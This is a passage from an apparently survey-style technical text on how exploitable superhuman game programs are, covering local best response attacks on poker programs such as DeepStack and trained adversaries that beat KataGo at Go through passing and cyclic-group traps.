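The losses could come from grouping the cards or from leaving out bet sizes. To separate the two, Lisý and Bowling restricted the attacker to bets in its opponent's reduced game. With only those bets, the attack won 4,789 mbb against Hyperborean 2014 in the last two rounds, and it won no more with the longer list of 56 bets. Hyperborean had solved its reduced game quite accurately, so nearly all of this loss came from grouping the cards. For Hyperborean 2013, adding unfamiliar bets raised the loss only from 4,743 to 5,062 mbb.

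Removing the card groups exposed the other weakness, the missing bet sizes. The special program distinguished every hand, but to keep the computation manageable it used only four actions (fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in) and stacks of 100 big blinds. It still took about 14 CPU-years to compute. When an opponent makes a bet that such a program's reduced game leaves out, the program has to translate it into one that the game includes. It might treat a bet of twice the pot as a pot-sized bet, for instance, and then play on with the wrong pot size. With 56 bet sizes, the attack won 2,403 mbb per hand. With only a minimum bet, all-in and bets of two, four and eight times the pot, it won 1,849. When the program chose at random between nearby translations, it still lost 1,981.

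These programs had come close to equilibrium in the games they trained on. The regret bound did not cover the real game, and an attacker looking one step ahead could find the differences between the training games and the real one.

### What the attack misses

Local best response can also fail badly. Against a player who calls every bet, the best response is to wait until all five public cards are out and then go all-in whenever the chance of winning is above one half. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 when it could bet the pot or go all-in in every round, because it went all-in as soon as it became the favourite and sometimes fell behind when later cards came. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49. When it could only fold or call, it won nothing.

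The same tendency to bet too early explains why the attacker beat Slumbot by only 763 mbb when it could use 56 bet sizes from the start, but by 3,763 mbb when it had to wait to use them. Extra options can weaken this attack, though they could never weaken a true best response.

A program that beats local best response by hundreds of mbb per hand may still have a weakness that a professional could make a living by exploiting. The clearest example is the special program without card groups. Inside its own four-action game, Lisý and Bowling could calculate a full best response, which won 90 mbb per hand, while local best response lost 536 with the same actions. For comparison, a team of professionals beat the program Claudico by 91 mbb per hand in 2015, which one report called a huge margin.

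### DeepStack

DeepStack avoids card grouping and bet translation in its own decisions by leaving most of the computation until it has to act. It starts from the exact cards and bets on the table and runs CFR on the next part of the game. Before the turn, this look-ahead stops at the end of the betting round, and a neural network estimates what each possible hand is worth to each player from there. Between decisions, DeepStack stores the probability of each hand it might hold and a cap on what the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. The new solution must respect those caps, so it can't introduce a weakness that the previous solution didn't have.

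In late 2016 DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 486 ± 40 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand after a statistical correction for luck. It beat 10 of the 11 players who completed their 3,000 hands by a statistically significant margin.

Moravčík and colleagues attacked it with local best response in four settings:

| Attacker's options | Attacker's result (mbb per hand) |
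|---|---|
| Fold or call before the flop and in every later round | −428 ± 87 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet or all-in on the turn and river | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes on the turn and river | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes on the flop only | −602 ± 214 |

They chose the last setting because DeepStack relies most heavily on its network on the flop. The third is the most informative, since every earlier program had lost at least 2,403 mbb to an attacker with 56 bet sizes late in the hand. DeepStack evidently lacks the large, simple weaknesses of its predecessors. The other results are weaker evidence, because in the first two settings the attacker did about as badly or worse against the program without card groups, which was heavily exploitable in other settings.

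There is also a theorem. If the network's values are always accurate to within ε and each decision uses T rounds of CFR, DeepStack's exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ depend only on the game. It does not give a figure for the actual program. Moravčík and colleagues measured the network's average error on randomly generated situations, while the theorem needs a limit on the error wherever the program uses the network. To play at human speed, DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes in its look-ahead, and they acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

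### Libratus, ReBeL and Student of Games

Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Schmid explains that it played the early rounds from a strategy prepared in advance for a simplified version of the game, then calculated a new strategy during play once the rest of the hand was small enough to solve to the end. Brown and Sandholm studied the exploitability of this kind of re-solving in smaller games, but they do not appear to have published a local best response result for Libratus itself, so the evidence for the complete program consists of its matches.

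*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown et al., 2020) presented ReBeL, which learns from self-play with search, much as AlphaZero does. Local best response lost 881 ± 94 mbb per hand to ReBeL when calling through the first two rounds and then choosing among folding, calling, a pot-sized bet and all-in. ReBeL's exact exploitability has been calculated only in smaller games. Schmid, one of DeepStack's developers, objects that ReBeL's search relies on finding the same solution during play that produced its values in training. A program built that way cannot safely search for longer, or look ahead differently, than it did in training.

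*Student of Games* (2021) describes a single program for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. In no-limit hold'em, the program beat a 2019 version of Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb per hand. It also beat local best response by 434 ± 9 mbb per hand, but this attacker was only allowed to fold or call. That restricted test does not distinguish robust programs from fragile ones. Under the same restriction, local best response had lost 428 to DeepStack and 424 to the program without card groups, yet the latter lost thousands once the attacker could bet.

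The stronger evidence for Student of Games comes from Leduc poker and a small Scotland Yard map, where the researchers could compute exploitability exactly. A program that searches during play may play the same situation differently depending on its earlier searches, so the researchers built complete strategies from 50 random seeds and reported the lowest, average and highest exploitability. Exploitability fell with more training and more search.

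### Learned best responses

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific parts of local best response with learning. Their attacker also has access to its opponent's strategy and uses it to calculate the probability of each hidden hand. It samples hands according to those probabilities and searches ahead from each, using a neural network to propose actions and evaluate the positions where the search stops. The network learns from the results of the attacker's games. Unlike local best response, the attacker can find plans that take several actions to succeed.

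They compared the two methods on simple rule-based players in a version of hold'em, for which they could work out the right answers. The table shows NashConv, the combined loss from both seats, in big blinds.

| Player under attack | Exact | Learned best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

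Local best response does better against the player who always calls, because it assumes nobody will bet again, and that opponent never bets. Against random play it misses more than a third of the possible winnings, because winning the most from such an opponent requires planning ahead.

In the experiment most relevant to self-play, Timbers and colleagues trained a program for 100,000 games of Leduc poker with A2C, a standard learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than predicted. The resulting pair of strategies was slightly easier to exploit than random play, with a NashConv of 4.78 compared with 4.74. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the figures were 1.58 and 1.56. The learned attacker found most of the weakness, winning 4.46 in Leduc poker and 1.53 in Liar's Dice.

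A2C has no mechanism for reaching a mixed equilibrium, and Timbers and colleagues did not expect it to do well, so the result applies to plain self-play with an unsuitable algorithm, not to every kind of self-play. The program probably learned to prefer definite actions that worked against its latest self, which made it predictable, as can happen in rock-paper-scissors. An ordinary match would have hidden much of this weakness. A nearly perfect strategy computed with CFR+ won 0.72 per hand against the A2C program, only about 30% of what a best response could have won.

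Self-play learners have done better in full-size poker. In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a no-limit network in three days against a pool of its own strongest earlier versions, which makes training less likely to cycle through the same strategies. The network beat Slumbot by 111 mbb per hand and local best response by about 336 over 40,000 hands. Li and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network flawless. They also describe how to attack a program by training a second network against it, but the only exploitability result they report for their own network comes from local best response.

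### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The most recent exploitability test of a no-limit program is from September 2026. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a network by self-play for four days. The network learns which bet sizes to use instead of choosing from a fixed list, so it does not need to translate unfamiliar sizes into listed ones. Training also penalizes moving too far from a reference strategy, which counteracts the cycling that plain self-play can produce. Over 900,000 hands, the network was level with the current Slumbot, at 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb per hand.

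Kubíček and colleagues give the local best response value as −1,622.7 ± 158.9. On the usual convention this is the attacker's average result in mbb, which would mean that the attacker lost more than twice what it would have lost by always folding. The attacker had to call every bet in the first two rounds, and could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in only in the last two. In the same setting it had lost 383 to DeepStack. A positive local best response result is informative, but the size of a negative one carries very little information, so the larger loss doesn't show that the new network is four times as hard to exploit. An attacker that has to call early bets loses heavily to any program that bets large amounts early with good hands, and that loss is little evidence of how the program would fare against someone free to fold.

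Most other recent evaluations are matches. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a self-play network that beat the 2022 version of Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb per hand over a million hands, without searching during play. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that the search-based program of the poker training company GTO Wizard beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand. Slumbot has become the standard opponent largely because researchers have access to it. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), the annual competition ended in 2018, and Slumbot's developer opened the program to outside researchers in 2021. Since the 2016 version lost thousands of mbb per hand to a simple attack, beating its successors does not establish that a program is hard to exploit. Li and colleagues even beat Slumbot by 57 mbb per hand with a program of hand-written rules.

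In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained separate networks to beat a self-play program at a three-player version of Liar's Poker, a smaller bluffing game in which players bid on the digits of hidden numbers. The networks won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of the program and about 0.25 against later versions. Self-play had made the program harder to exploit but had not removed the weakness. Even an equilibrium strategy would not guarantee safety in a three-player game.

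Better attacks on no-limit programs are possible. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that if the opponent's strategy is fixed, an attacker can find its best reply within a look-ahead of several actions in a single backward pass, without the many iterations that CFR needs. The attacker knows its own hand, so it has to consider only the opponent's possible hands. Such an attack could find traps that local best response misses by considering only one action at a time.

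### Why some poker programs are hard to exploit

Cepheus is hard to exploit because its training covered all of limit hold'em. Programs for no-limit hold'em cannot cover the whole game, so DeepStack's developers trained its network on randomly generated situations instead of relying on games between copies of the program. They created ten million situations on the turn and a million on the flop, varying the public cards, pot sizes and probabilities for each player's hands. They deliberately included combinations that good players would rarely reach, because CFR might encounter them while computing a solution. An opponent who plays strangely is therefore less likely to produce situations unlike those in the network's training data.

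DeepStack's search also makes it harder to exploit. Within the look-ahead, CFR adjusts the imagined opponent's strategy along with DeepStack's own, so it soon stops favoring plans that depend on the opponent playing badly. The solution also assigns probabilities to several actions where always choosing the same one would be predictable. If the opponent makes an unusual bet, DeepStack computes a new reply to that exact bet.

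How much each of these features contributes is hard to determine. The networks of Li and colleagues and of Kubíček and colleagues learned from self-play and use no search during play, yet local best response lost to them too. Either self-play with suitable precautions is enough to produce robust no-limit play, or local best response is too weak to detect their remaining weaknesses. The published tests do not show which is true.

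Researchers have computed exact exploitability only for programs that play limit hold'em or smaller games. In no-limit hold'em, every exploitability figure for a complete program is a lower bound. Nobody has yet shown that DeepStack, or any other no-limit program, would lose less to its best response than by folding every hand.

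## Trained adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker, so it cannot attack a Go program. An attacker in Go has to learn how to win, and the method for training one comes from work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues took finished programs that controlled humanoid bodies in a physics simulator and trained an adversary against each one. The programs had learned by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

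In one of the games, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained by self-play succeeded 47% of the time. The adversary succeeded 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether seeing the adversary made the runner fall, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner's network a constant value in place of its opponent's position. This blinded runner did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of the time, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary must have found particular postures that made the runner fall, rather than winning just by being unfamiliar, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

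Other victims were harder to beat. In sumo wrestling, a player who falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling adversary. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. It also performed poorly when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies. Training the runner further against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary trained against the improved runner, which lay down where the runner would trip over it, won at least as often as the first one had.

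Self-play had clearly not brought these victims to an equilibrium. But the robots were clumsy by human standards, and a slight change in their movements could topple them. A superhuman Go program chooses among separate moves and can search ahead to check each one, so it might not have shared these weaknesses.

### An attack on a copy of AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues tested their learned best response on Go as well as poker. Their victims followed the AlphaZero method and used 800 search visits per move. Running that full search for every victim reply the attacker considered would have taken a great deal of compute, so the attacker's search took the replies directly from the victim's policy head.

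Two victim programs were trained with different targets for their value heads. The first learned to predict the final result, as in AlphaZero, and the second learned to match its own estimate from 25 moves later. The second program won about 77% of its games against the first, but it lost about 40% of its games to the attacker, compared with 20% for the first. Both loss rates are only lower bounds on exploitability. Still, a developer who chose between the programs by playing them against each other would have picked the one that lost more often to this attack.

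The attacker improved greatly when it started with easier opponents. Timbers and colleagues trained it first against a victim with one visit per move, then 10, and gradually up to 800. They report a win rate of around 90% with this method. Wang and colleagues read the plotted results as win rates of 90% against a victim without search and 65% against one with 800 visits.

It is unclear whether this victim was superhuman. It never played a person or a public program of superhuman strength, and it is proprietary, so outsiders cannot test it. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of results between other programs, and their estimates ranged from roughly the top 300 human players to slightly above Lee Sedol. The conference paper by Timbers and colleagues does not describe how the attacker won its games, so it is unclear whether the wins all exploited the same weakness.

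### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and its training had taken the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a single V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. They targeted its strongest reliably rated network of 2022.

The attacker has gray-box access to the victim, meaning it can submit any position to the victim's network and see the output but cannot read the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. The victim does not learn during the attack. In the games, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

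Victim-play, the method used to train the adversary, resembles AlphaZero-style training, except that the adversary plays against a frozen victim, KataGo, instead of a copy of itself. The adversary learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, because learning from the victim's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo as well as to beat it.

The adversary's tree search needs a change too, because its own policy head would be a poor guide to KataGo's moves. Wang and colleagues therefore use two rules in the search tree:

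- When it is the adversary's turn, the search picks the move with the highest total, using the usual formula with the adversary's own policy and value heads.
- When it is the victim's turn, the search draws a move at random from the probabilities given by the victim's policy head.

The averages and visit counts in the formula then leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there.

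This change makes traps attractive. Suppose a move wins if the opponent ignores it but loses if the opponent gives the correct reply. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent wants to win, so it concentrates on the correct reply and eventually values the move at −1, a certain loss. If KataGo's policy head gives the correct reply a probability of only 5%, the adversary's search values the same move at

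0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

and plays it.

This is a nearly perfect model of KataGo playing without search, but it underestimates a KataGo that searches, since the search may find the correct reply. Wang and colleagues also tested a recursive version, which runs the victim's own search every time the victim is to move in the adversary's tree. This version is much more accurate but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 could need almost 2.5 million evaluations to choose one move. They trained their adversaries with the non-recursive version.

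The adversary's network needs about a fiftieth of the computation per position that KataGo's does. It starts from random parameters, partly because gray-box access rules out copying KataGo's, and partly to make it more likely to find weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger player. At first, it would lose practically every game against the full-strength victim and learn very little from the results. KataGo's training method helps because the network also learns to predict more than the result, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game, and it can learn this from lost games.

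The rest of the solution is a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary can start against an early, weak one and move on to the next when the adversary wins more than half its games. After it has worked through the networks, the final one plays with more and more visits. Timbers and colleagues varied only the number of visits in their curriculum.

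### The passing attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. It faced six of KataGo's networks in turn, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. After about 92,000 games and 20.4 days of V100 time, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games.

The adversary secures a small territory in one corner and scatters stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo has overwhelming control. KataGo then passes, apparently with a huge lead. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scores its corner, while its scattered stones prevent KataGo from scoring most of the empty points around them.

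Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, but it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted its own win rate almost exactly, so the outcome was not too hard for a neural network to predict.

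Even crude strategies exploited the same weakness. One program plays random legal moves as close to the edge as possible and passes whenever that would win the game. Playing White, it won 45% of games against the 2022 network without search, mostly because White receives extra points. An older KataGo network without search lost every game both to this program and to one that played random moves all over the board.

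A little search by KataGo stopped the attack. When KataGo searched with eight visits per move, the trained adversary's win rate fell from 100% to 15%. With the recursive search, which correctly predicts what a searching victim will do, the adversary still won 88% of games at eight visits but only 8% at 16, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

KataGo would have won these games under human scoring, so a natural objection is that the attack exploits a scoring convention and has little to do with Go. Some people suspected that KataGo passed because it had learned, or was configured, to play under human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all such settings and that KataGo was playing under rules it had trained on. The rules vary during KataGo's training, and the network receives the current ones as input. The rules used in the attack were at least as common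 in training as any other set. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimates that they made up a few per cent of the games, or 10–20% including sets that differ only in irrelevant details.

This reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake, because its goal was to win under the stated rules. It does not show that KataGo misjudged which stones were alive, or that it would have lost a game scored by humans. Since 32 visits are enough to prevent the mistake, the passing attack alone would be weak evidence that KataGo is exploitable at superhuman strength.

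### The fix and its side effect

Wang and colleagues fixed the problem with a hard-coded rule. The patched KataGo may pass only when it has no legal moves outside territory it would keep even if it passed on every remaining turn. It may not play inside that territory, so it cannot fill in its own eyes. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. Against the original, the patched version won 45.6% of games without search and 46.1% with 2,048 visits each.

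The rule creates a new weakness. Sometimes both players have stones in a standoff where whoever moves first loses theirs, so both should leave the area alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass must eventually move there. In one example, the unpatched KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version gives up its stones and loses by 25.5. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random parameters, learned to set up this situation repeatedly. It beat the patched program but lost to the original, so it was exploiting the patch rather than a weakness left by self-play.

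### The cyclic attack

After the patch removed passing as a shortcut, Wang and colleagues repeated the training from scratch against the patched program. They used a much longer curriculum, which began with one of KataGo's earliest and smallest networks and went through 11 networks without search. It then increased the final network's search in steps from 2 to 131,072 visits.

The adversary's early wins against weak networks followed no consistent plan that an expert could identify. After about 220 million training steps, it was regularly beating the strongest KataGo network when that network played without search. Its final strategy was to lure KataGo into building one enormous group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. KataGo often lost the group by filling in one of its last two liberties. This worked only if KataGo did not look a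 move or so ahead, and the adversary won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

At about 270 million steps, the adversary settled on a different target, a cyclic group, which is a closed ring of connected stones around other stones. It still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps. The traps that eventually worked put more moves between KataGo's fatal mistake and the capture, so its search had to look further ahead.

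The finished adversary, at 545 million steps, used 600 visits per move in all the following matches.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

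The results at 4,096 visits are the most important because KataGo is far stronger than any human at that setting and the samples are large. The original program lost at least as often as the patched one, so the attack does not depend on any odd behaviour caused by the patch. Wang and colleagues also checked that the adversary was not winning through early passes.

The last two rows are less precise. With 50 games, a win rate of 72% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the drop from 82% could be due to chance. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also ran many parts of KataGo's search in parallel, 1,024 at once for ten million visits. This weakens play somewhat compared with making the same number of visits one after another. More search does help, but KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move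 on a good home computer.

Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, at most 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute was almost as effective, winning 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 4.7% won 65%. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but its share of compute was higher because each game against a victim with a large search takes a lot of computation.

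The adversary usually wins or loses by a large margin, because it gives away most of the board to set up a single capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website where Wang and colleagues publish their game records, includes eight games against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary won six of them, by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. The trap also needs space, so the adversary never builds the ring and never wins on boards smaller than 12×12.

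These results describe the 2022 version of KataGo. Its developers have since trained it on cyclic positions, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, 2024) found that a retrained cyclic adversary still won 56% of its games against a May 2024 network with 65,536 visits.

### A cyclic game, stage by stage

An expert player among Wang and colleagues analysed a typical game in which the adversary, playing White, beat the patched KataGo, which used 1,600 visits.

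In the opening (moves 1–19), the adversary plays poor, unconventional moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is already above 90%. A strong human playing Black would also consider the position very favourable.

From move 20, the adversary sets up bait by starting a small group in the top left that any strong player would consider dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, which leaves the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it tends not to answer moves there.

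The encirclement begins at move 74, when the adversary starts to use its apparently dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it gets KataGo to surround them with a closed ring of stones. Meanwhile, the adversary builds a wall around the outside, so that KataGo's ring lies between two groups of the adversary's stones.

Just before move 189, KataGo has one last chance to save the ring. A straightforward move would do it and win the game by a huge margin. The expert considers the move trivial for a human of KataGo's usual strength, and thinks someone with only a few months' experience might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after the adversary's move 189 the ring can no longer be saved.

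**Capture.** The ring is now dead, and KataGo cannot recover, though the game lasts another 109 moves. The capture removes the ring from the board and frees the stones inside it.

In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. Wu suspects that the network counts the liberties of a ring more than once and so greatly overestimates the ring's safety.

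The adversary also makes mistakes. In all ten of its losses that the expert examined, it had built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In six, KataGo broke out before the adversary had a clear chance to capture, though often with moves it might have played anyway to finish off a won game. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but did not, and KataGo saved the ring. In some of these games, the adversary delayed because it modelled KataGo as playing without search and so predicted that KataGo would continue to leave the ring undefended.

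Better modelling could have won the adversary some of these games. It lost nine games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of them it had a certain win at some point. Wang and colleagues returned to the last such position in each of the five games and gave the adversary the recursive search. It found a correct move every time, though the number of KataGo visits it needed to simulate ranged from 10 to 100,000. If it had gone on to win all five games, it would have won 46 out of 50 instead of 41.

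### Transfer to other networks and programs

An attack trained on one network does not necessarily work on another, even a weaker one. By the end of its training, the passing adversary won almost every game against the 2022 network but only around 22% against the older network it first trained against. The cyclic adversary worked well against that older network but poorly against one of KataGo's earliest. When far ahead, this very early network played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group. The expert thinks it was no better at seeing the trap.

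Wang and colleagues then tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs that had learned by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so its opponents' replies kept differing from its predictions.

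Although these win rates are low, a player of the adversary's standard would normally win none of these games. Even the best professionals almost never beat such programs. The results suggest that the weakness comes from something the three programs share rather than an accident in one training run. People who have learned the strategy can also adapt it to each opponent, and have used it to beat several top programs.

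The cyclic adversary does badly against people. Wang and colleagues report that one of them, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White, and beat the passing adversary even more easily. The results are therefore non-transitive, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and a human amateur beats the adversary. Two games are a small sample, but the adversary's low rank on the public server supports the same conclusion.

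The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary because it used KataGo without search to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model would have helped much, since the adversary had trouble even with other versions of KataGo.

### Is any imperfect player beatable?

Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, but say that these could have been quite hard to find. This is a reply to the possible objection that the result is unsurprising because every Go program loses to some sequence of moves, which a large enough search will find.

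Training the adversary took 2,223 days of V100 time, more than four times the 513 days that the first published version of KataGo needed to overtake ELF OpenGo, which was already superhuman. That much computing could train an excellent ordinary Go player, so the budget alone does not show whether the adversary wins by exploiting a weakness or by playing well. But an ordinary player would not get the adversary's results. On the ratings that Wang and colleagues calculate, that first version of KataGo with 1,600 visits would win fewer than one game in 200 against the 2022 network with 512. The adversary won 97% of its games against the same network with 4,096 visits, while playing too badly to beat a novice.

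The adversary follows a general plan rather than a memorized sequence of moves. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's search is partly random, so the games differ, and the adversary won with both colours in games of very different lengths. The cyclic attack therefore shows that KataGo misjudges a whole class of positions that ordinary players handle easily, whereas an exploit that depended on an exact sequence would show only that KataGo is imperfect.

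Self-play had made KataGo's weaknesses hard to discover. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Finding the cyclic attack took the equivalent of about six years on a single V100 GPU. But an expert who studied the adversary's games could then carry out the attack without a computer's help, even when KataGo used 100,000 visits per move.

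## Why Go programs misjudge the positions that beat them

KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because its network badly misjudges large rings of stones and its search rarely corrects the mistake in time. Some researchers attribute the misjudgement to the network's design, and others to self-play or the rarity of rings in the training games. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions, and experiments have tested several of them.

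### KataGo's evaluations during a lost game

KataGo remains confident of winning until shortly before it loses the ring. Wang and colleagues compared the actual results of games with KataGo's estimated chances of winning at 4,096 visits per move. They used cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 50% forecast scores 0.69 whatever the result, while a 99% forecast of victory scores 4.6 if the program loses. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's error stayed high for most of the game and came close to its normal self-play level only 40 to 50 moves from the end.

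In some games the losing program's estimate swings wildly before it settles on a loss. In one game it reversed suddenly several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone. The adversary's network, which had trained on thousands of such games, gave estimates that changed much more slowly and were less confident. A network can therefore learn that these positions are uncertain.

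### What changes when the ring is broken

The best evidence that the ring itself causes the error comes from positions edited by hand. Wang and colleagues took positions with a large ring and broke the ring with the smallest change they could find, such as swapping the colour of one stone. In a position they constructed for the purpose, the edit did not change the score, the best next moves, or any group's liberties or status. In another, from a real game, it changed the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated each position very differently before and after the edit.

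David Wu, KataGo's developer, described similar tests in a 2023 comment on the online essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He was responding to a doubt that rings fully explain the error, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu found that the error disappears when the surrounding group no longer links back to itself, even if the stones inside are still completely surrounded. Whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring made no difference.

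The ring may not have to be complete, though, since KataGo also misjudged at least one group that was one stone short of a ring.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. Each layer of KataGo's 2022 network computes 256 channels, which are grids with one number for every point on the board. They compared nine versions of the network, the last two trained on ring positions. On a board with a ring, the newest version's numbers stayed close to the 2022 network's up to about layer 11, and the gap became pronounced from around layer 21. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board.

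The same channels changed when the researchers kept the 2022 network and broke the ring instead. The change was weaker when the ring was safe anyway. There was no change in a control pair where the ring was already broken on both boards, so moving a stone was not enough to cause one.

These channels clearly respond to rings, but they may not be the source of the mistake. The networks start to diverge several layers earlier, and Wang and colleagues suggest that layer 26 may only show the effects of an earlier error. They did not test this more directly by altering the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation improved.

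### A counting rule that fails on rings

Wu's explanation starts from KataGo's design as a convolutional network, in which each layer updates a point using the 3×3 block of points around it. Information about a distant stone therefore has to travel from neighbour to neighbour, one layer at a time.

Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. Suppose a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own. It passes four to the west, and a separate count travels east. This works if the group has ends, even if it branches, because each count starts at one end and finishes at another.

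A ring has no ends, so the totals can keep going round and include the same liberties again. The 2022 network has more than 40 layers, so a message that moves one point per layer could travel round a 16-stone ring twice, and five real liberties might register as ten. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already counted, which is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity. Wu compares the mistake to a common programming error, in which a program explores a network of connections without marking the places it has visited, so it works on branching structures but fails on loops.

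In a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu applies the same idea to eyes. If KataGo counted one eye twice, a dead group would seem completely safe. This would explain KataGo's extreme confidence better than a few extra liberties would. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

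The theory fits the results of breaking the ring. Wu also found the same severe errors in three other convolutional programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. He was more than 70% confident that convolution combined with a shortage of examples was the main cause of the errors. But he had not found the counting rule in the network, and he said he had no idea whether a different design would do better.

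### Replacing the convolutions

The obvious test was to build a strong Go program without convolutions. Members of Wang's team had already tried networks in which each layer covers a wider area of the board, and these were no better. But those networks had trained on KataGo's old games, so they might have learned its mistakes.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. In a transformer, every point on the board can draw on information from every other point within a single layer, so information doesn't need to pass step by step along a chain of stones. Their transformer learned only from games against itself, whereas earlier ones for Go had learned from games played by humans or convolutional programs.

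The finished network had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train on V100s, about 3.5% of what KataGo's 2022 network needed. It was weaker than a convolutional program given the same computing power per move, but with 32,768 visits it reached about the level of the best humans. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, lists its rating as 3,877, based on games against KataGo. It also ranked among the top players on a public Go server and, using 65,536 visits, won two of three games against professionals.

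At 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78% of its games to a version of the cyclic adversary trained further against it. The new adversary still wins by capturing a ring, but it tends to build small groups inside the ring and fill most of the board with stones. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, where the original adversary never manages to build one against KataGo.

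Even without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer is well below full strength at that setting, but the result is close to the 3.5% that the same adversary won against ELF OpenGo, a convolutional program.

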